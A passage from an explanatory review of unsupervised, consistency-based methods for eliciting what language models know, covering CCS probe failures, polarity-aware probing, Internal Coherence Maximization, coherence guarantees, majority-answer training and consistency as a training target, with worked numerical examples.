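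These proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe can learn only what the hidden states make available. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, on the task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment dropped to 50%, and many of them identified the random word perfectly. This is surprising because detecting the word is not enough to get a low loss. The probe must give a high value to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low value to the other two combinations. Chinchilla's hidden states must have contained this combination of word and label,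 and it stood out more than the sentiment of the review.

Real data rarely contain such odd markers, so Farquhar and colleagues also inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes then classified the reviews by Alice's opinion instead of the reviews' own sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the same effect appeared only when the opinion was repeated several times. They acknowledge that the probe might only detect whether Alice's word matches the label, rather than represent her opinion.

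A third experiment avoids that problem because Alice never states her opinion on the text in question. The prompt says that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes answered as Alice would about companies, while still classifying other topics well. PCA mostly gave the correct answers here. A supervised probe worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers were still in the hidden states.

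Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more consistency rules to have the same problem, because a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, which can also be consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) locates the weakness in CCS's third step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

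### The same argument for paraphrases

Invariance has the same limitation. If a property depends only on what a statement means, it stays the same in every wording, whatever the property is. Adding the rule that negation must reverse the property excludes some candidates but leaves many others:

| Property of a statement | Same in every wording? | Reversed by negation? |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | Yes | Yes |
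| It is false | Yes | Yes |
| Alice believes it (if she is consistent and has a view) | Yes | Yes |
| It is true and about animals, or false and about something else | Yes | Yes |
| It is about animals | Yes | No |
| It contains the word "not" | No | Usually |

A paraphrase test excludes only the last of these. Further rules of logic can exclude more. For example, Burns and colleagues note that conjunctions could in principle show which end of a probe means "true". A conjunction, "A and B", is true only if both parts are, so conjunctions should be true less often than their parts. That would exclude "it is false", but a person with consistent false beliefs would still pass every test of logic.

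### Polarity-Aware CCS

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, AAAI 2026) extends CCS to test whether a model's hidden states distinguish harmful statements from safe ones. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Other pairs differ only in the word "not".

Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so the probe gives four probabilities per pair. Call them s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. The two scores are

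polar consistency = ± ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²]

contradiction index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Polar consistency compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other, which should have similar probabilities. It is positive if the probe favors the same statement with both endings and negative if it doesn't. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Ideally, both scores are close to zero. The paper illustrates them with simulated values:

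| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favors the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The researchers tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters and used two controls. One replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so the two statements no longer contradicted each other. In the larger models, this changed the scores by 0.27 and 0.32 on average. The other control compared pairs that differ by "not" with a mixed set that also included freely worded pairs, and the scores differed by only 0.03 and 0.07. "Not" appeared in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so a probe could not separate them by detecting that word alone.

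These controls partly answer the objection because they make it unlikely that the probe found an arbitrary marker like "Banana", at least in layers where it separated the statements well. But only 28% of layers in the larger models reached 75% accuracy.

The scores cannot show which statement a model favors. Swapping the safe and harmful statements in the formulas doesn't change either score, which is why the first two rows of the table look so similar. A probe that gives 0 to every text gets perfect scores on both, though its accuracy would reveal the problem. The probe might also have found what most people would approve of saying, which would pass both controls without being the model's own belief.

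### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, took a different approach in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the hidden states. A typical task is to label thousands of proposed answers as true or false. ICM gives each complete set of labels a score:

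score = α × Σ log P(label | item, all other labeled items) − number of contradictions

The sum, which the researchers call mutual predictability, is high if a pretrained model, trained only to predict text, can predict each label from all the others. If the model gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is 3 × ln 0.9 = −0.32. At 0.6 each, it is −1.53. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark different answers to the same math problem as true. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

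Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few items, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another item, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score improves. Otherwise keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.
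5. Repeat from step 2, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Consistency alone would not determine which labels are true. Wen and colleagues give the example of labeling "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true and the reverse claim as false. Swapping the two labels would be just as consistent. ICM selects the first labeling because the pretrained model has already learned what "harmless" means.

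The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources, next to the accuracy of CCS:

| Task | Reference labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | ICM's labels (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is the math solution correct?) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA (is the answer true?) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca (which reply is better?) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
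| Blog posts (which author is male?) | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

Each reference label for Alpaca came from a single crowd worker, which may explain why ICM did better than those labels. For the blog posts, people who tried the task were right only 60% of the time. The researchers also used ICM's labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Claude model rated it about as good on average as one trained with human labels, better at chat and safety but worse at math and code.

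Wen and colleagues then made label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. Models learned less from these. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's wrong labels probably reflect the model's misconceptions, and fine-tuning on them would turn those misconceptions into stable errors.

ICM did no better than guessing when the model had no way of knowing what the researchers wanted. They created pairs of poems and always counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. Without the check for contradictions, ICM also almost always gave every Alpaca item the same label, since identical labels are very easy to predict. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

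Wen and colleagues offer mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. It helps because the prompt names a concept, and the model's knowledge of that concept guides the search. But the poems show that ICM finds what the model associates with the prompt, which is not always what the researchers mean. Adding "Alice thinks it is true" to random items would test whether ICM can still find her opinion instead of the truth. Memorization is another concern, since Llama's training data may have included the public benchmarks. The researchers could not check this, but they point out that the data for the Claude assistant was certainly not in its pretraining.

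### Where the supervision comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical follow-up, explains how a method without labels can approach the accuracy of training with them. It argues that the pretrained model already contains the supervision, because it has learned from text in which true and sensible answers follow regular patterns.

They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

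coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer | earlier answers)

By this definition, the most coherent set of answers can differ from the set containing the most likely answer to each question. In the paper's example, a model guesses which sauces someone uses. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is therefore more coherent (−1.74 compared with −2.51). But when each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 compared with 0.3), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin.

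The coherent choice is more likely to get both sauces right, but by the model's own probabilities it gets only 30% of individual answers right on average, compared with 35% for mustard and ketchup. Greater coherence can therefore lower expected accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for methods that combine coherence with some labeled examples. With probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

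where N is the number of labeled examples and G = −2 × (coherence of the correct answers) + 1.44. Suppose δ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 labels. If the correct answers have a coherence of −10, the guaranteed accuracy is 77%. If they have a coherence of −100, because the model finds the truth much more surprising, it is only 36%.

The guarantee also disappears when labels are scarce. With 50 labels and a coherence of −10, it is already below zero. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when methods that use no labels should work. They also show that debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and keep revising their arguments, searches for coherent answers. Under their assumptions, debate settles on arguments that are coherent under the model's probabilities, and these arguments are true only to the extent that those probabilities favor the truth.

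### Training on the majority answer

*Flip-Flop Consistency* trains a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, training treats that answer as correct for all of them. If no answer has a majority, training skips the question.

Another part of the loss, called "representation alignment", compares the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the majority answer's text under each wording, not the model's hidden states. If all wordings confidently agree, it pulls these probabilities toward their average. Otherwise, it pulls the probabilities for the remaining wordings toward those for the wordings that chose the majority answer most confidently.

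The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings each. On average, pairwise agreement rose by 11.6 percentage points. Performance rose by 8.9 points, measured by F1, which combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the positive cases it finds. Training on the majority answer alone gave almost the same gains (11.7 and 8.4 points), so aligning the probabilities added little. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

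| Dataset | Agreement before → after (%) | F1 before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| ANLI R1 (does one text imply another?) | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| ANLI R3 (the same task, other texts) | 52.8 → 68.7 | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| WSC (what does the pronoun refer to?) | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

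On HellaSwag, the majority answer was usually right, and performance doubled. On ANLI R3, agreement rose by 16 points but F1 by only 5. On WiC, the model's answers were more consistent than on most other datasets, both before and after training, but it performed very badly. The researchers warn that a model that always gives the same label would have perfect agreement, so they report F1. They also used F1 on questions with known answers to choose which version of each model to keep, so the procedure was not entirely label-free.

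### What agreement measures after training

Training a model to agree with itself can make agreement useless as a warning sign. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings each. It gets 70 of them right in four wordings. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer in three wordings and the right one in two. Training then makes it give the majority answer every time:

| | Before training | After training |
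|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 70% |
| Mode agreement | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of mode agreement | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Before training, agreement is 0.8 when the majority answer is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, so it perfectly separates the two groups of questions. After training, agreement is 1 for every question and no longer indicates which answers are right. The model now always gives the wrong answer to the 30 questions where the majority was wrong, although it previously answered them correctly 40% of the time.

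In practice, training will rarely succeed this completely, so wordings left out of training remain a useful test. *Flip-Flop Consistency* also improved agreement on such wordings. This shows that the model learned more than a fixed list of prompts, but not that its majority answers were right. The same caution applies to *RoParQ*'s fine-tuning for stable answers and Kim and colleagues' loss against belief drift, which improved consistency without reliably improving accuracy or calibration. Qiu and colleagues found that optimizing too hard for coherence can make a model settle too early on a narrow set of answers, so they stopped optimizing before that happened.

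### Consistency and philosophical competence

Consistency would be most valuable as a training target in fields that have no answer key. Caspar Oesterheld ran a preliminary experiment on whether it could help models get better at philosophy. People disagree about whether insects are conscious, for example, so it is hard to know which answer to reward. But they usually agree that two equivalent questions should get the same answer.

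In the experiment, models rated critiques on conceptual topics. Oesterheld made small changes to the wording of critiques, 398 in all, and had each model rate both versions 20 to 40 times. The measure of inconsistency is

[(difference between average ratings)² − (sum of the two variances)/n] / variance of ratings across the dataset

where n is the number of ratings per version. The subtraction corrects for chance, since two averages will differ a little even if the rewording has no effect. For example, suppose the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, both variances are 0.04, and n is 25. The squared difference is 0.01, and the correction reduces it to 0.0068. Dividing by the overall variance keeps a model from looking consistent just because it gives every critique nearly the same rating. It creates another loophole, which Oesterheld points out: a model can lower its score by using extreme ratings more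 often.

Oesterheld then checked whether more consistent models also judged the critiques better. Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated with error at 0.38. Including one extremely inconsistent model that Oesterheld had left out lowers this to 0.19, which could easily be chance, but the rank correlation hardly changes (0.36 and 0.35). GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent.

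A commenter objected that consistency across rephrasings clearly increases with general capability. More capable models might then be both more consistent and better at philosophy, without either causing the other. Oesterheld describes scores on this dataset as closely following general capability, which supports the objection.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem by using a single model, GPT-5 Nano, with 116 randomly assembled prompts and varying temperatures. Prompts that made the model more consistent also tended to make it judge better, with a correlation of 0.24 (p = 0.0095). This is fairly good evidence of a link, but the link is weak, since consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error. With Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was only 0.03. Training is also a much stronger intervention than choosing among random prompts, and it could make a model more consistent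 without making it judge any better.

### Coherence leaves the objective open

In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) makes a more general case for consistency as a training target and clearly states its limits. He starts from theorems showing that behavior obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined set of beliefs or goals could explain it. For probabilities, the rule is that no combination of bets against the model can guarantee a profit. The largest guaranteed profit can then serve as a penalty in training.

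Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. A bettor can bet against both, staking half a unit on each. By Andrews's formula, the bettor gains 0.1 whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.1. The penalty also applies to differences between wordings. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 in one wording and 0.6 in another, the bettor can bet against rain at 0.7 and on rain at 0.6, for a certain profit of 0.05.

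The theorems make this penalty more complete than a list of separate checks, because if it is zero, no further test of the same answers can find an inconsistency in the model's probabilities. But a model that gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 every day in a desert also has a penalty of zero. A model can also pursue a harmful aim with perfectly consistent choices. Andrews therefore proposes using the penalties alongside other training signals, such as human feedback and comparison with real outcomes.

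Andrews also cites evidence that training a model for accuracy can make it more consistent. When researchers trained a forecasting model on how events turned out, its probabilities became more consistent with one another, although they did not train it for consistency.
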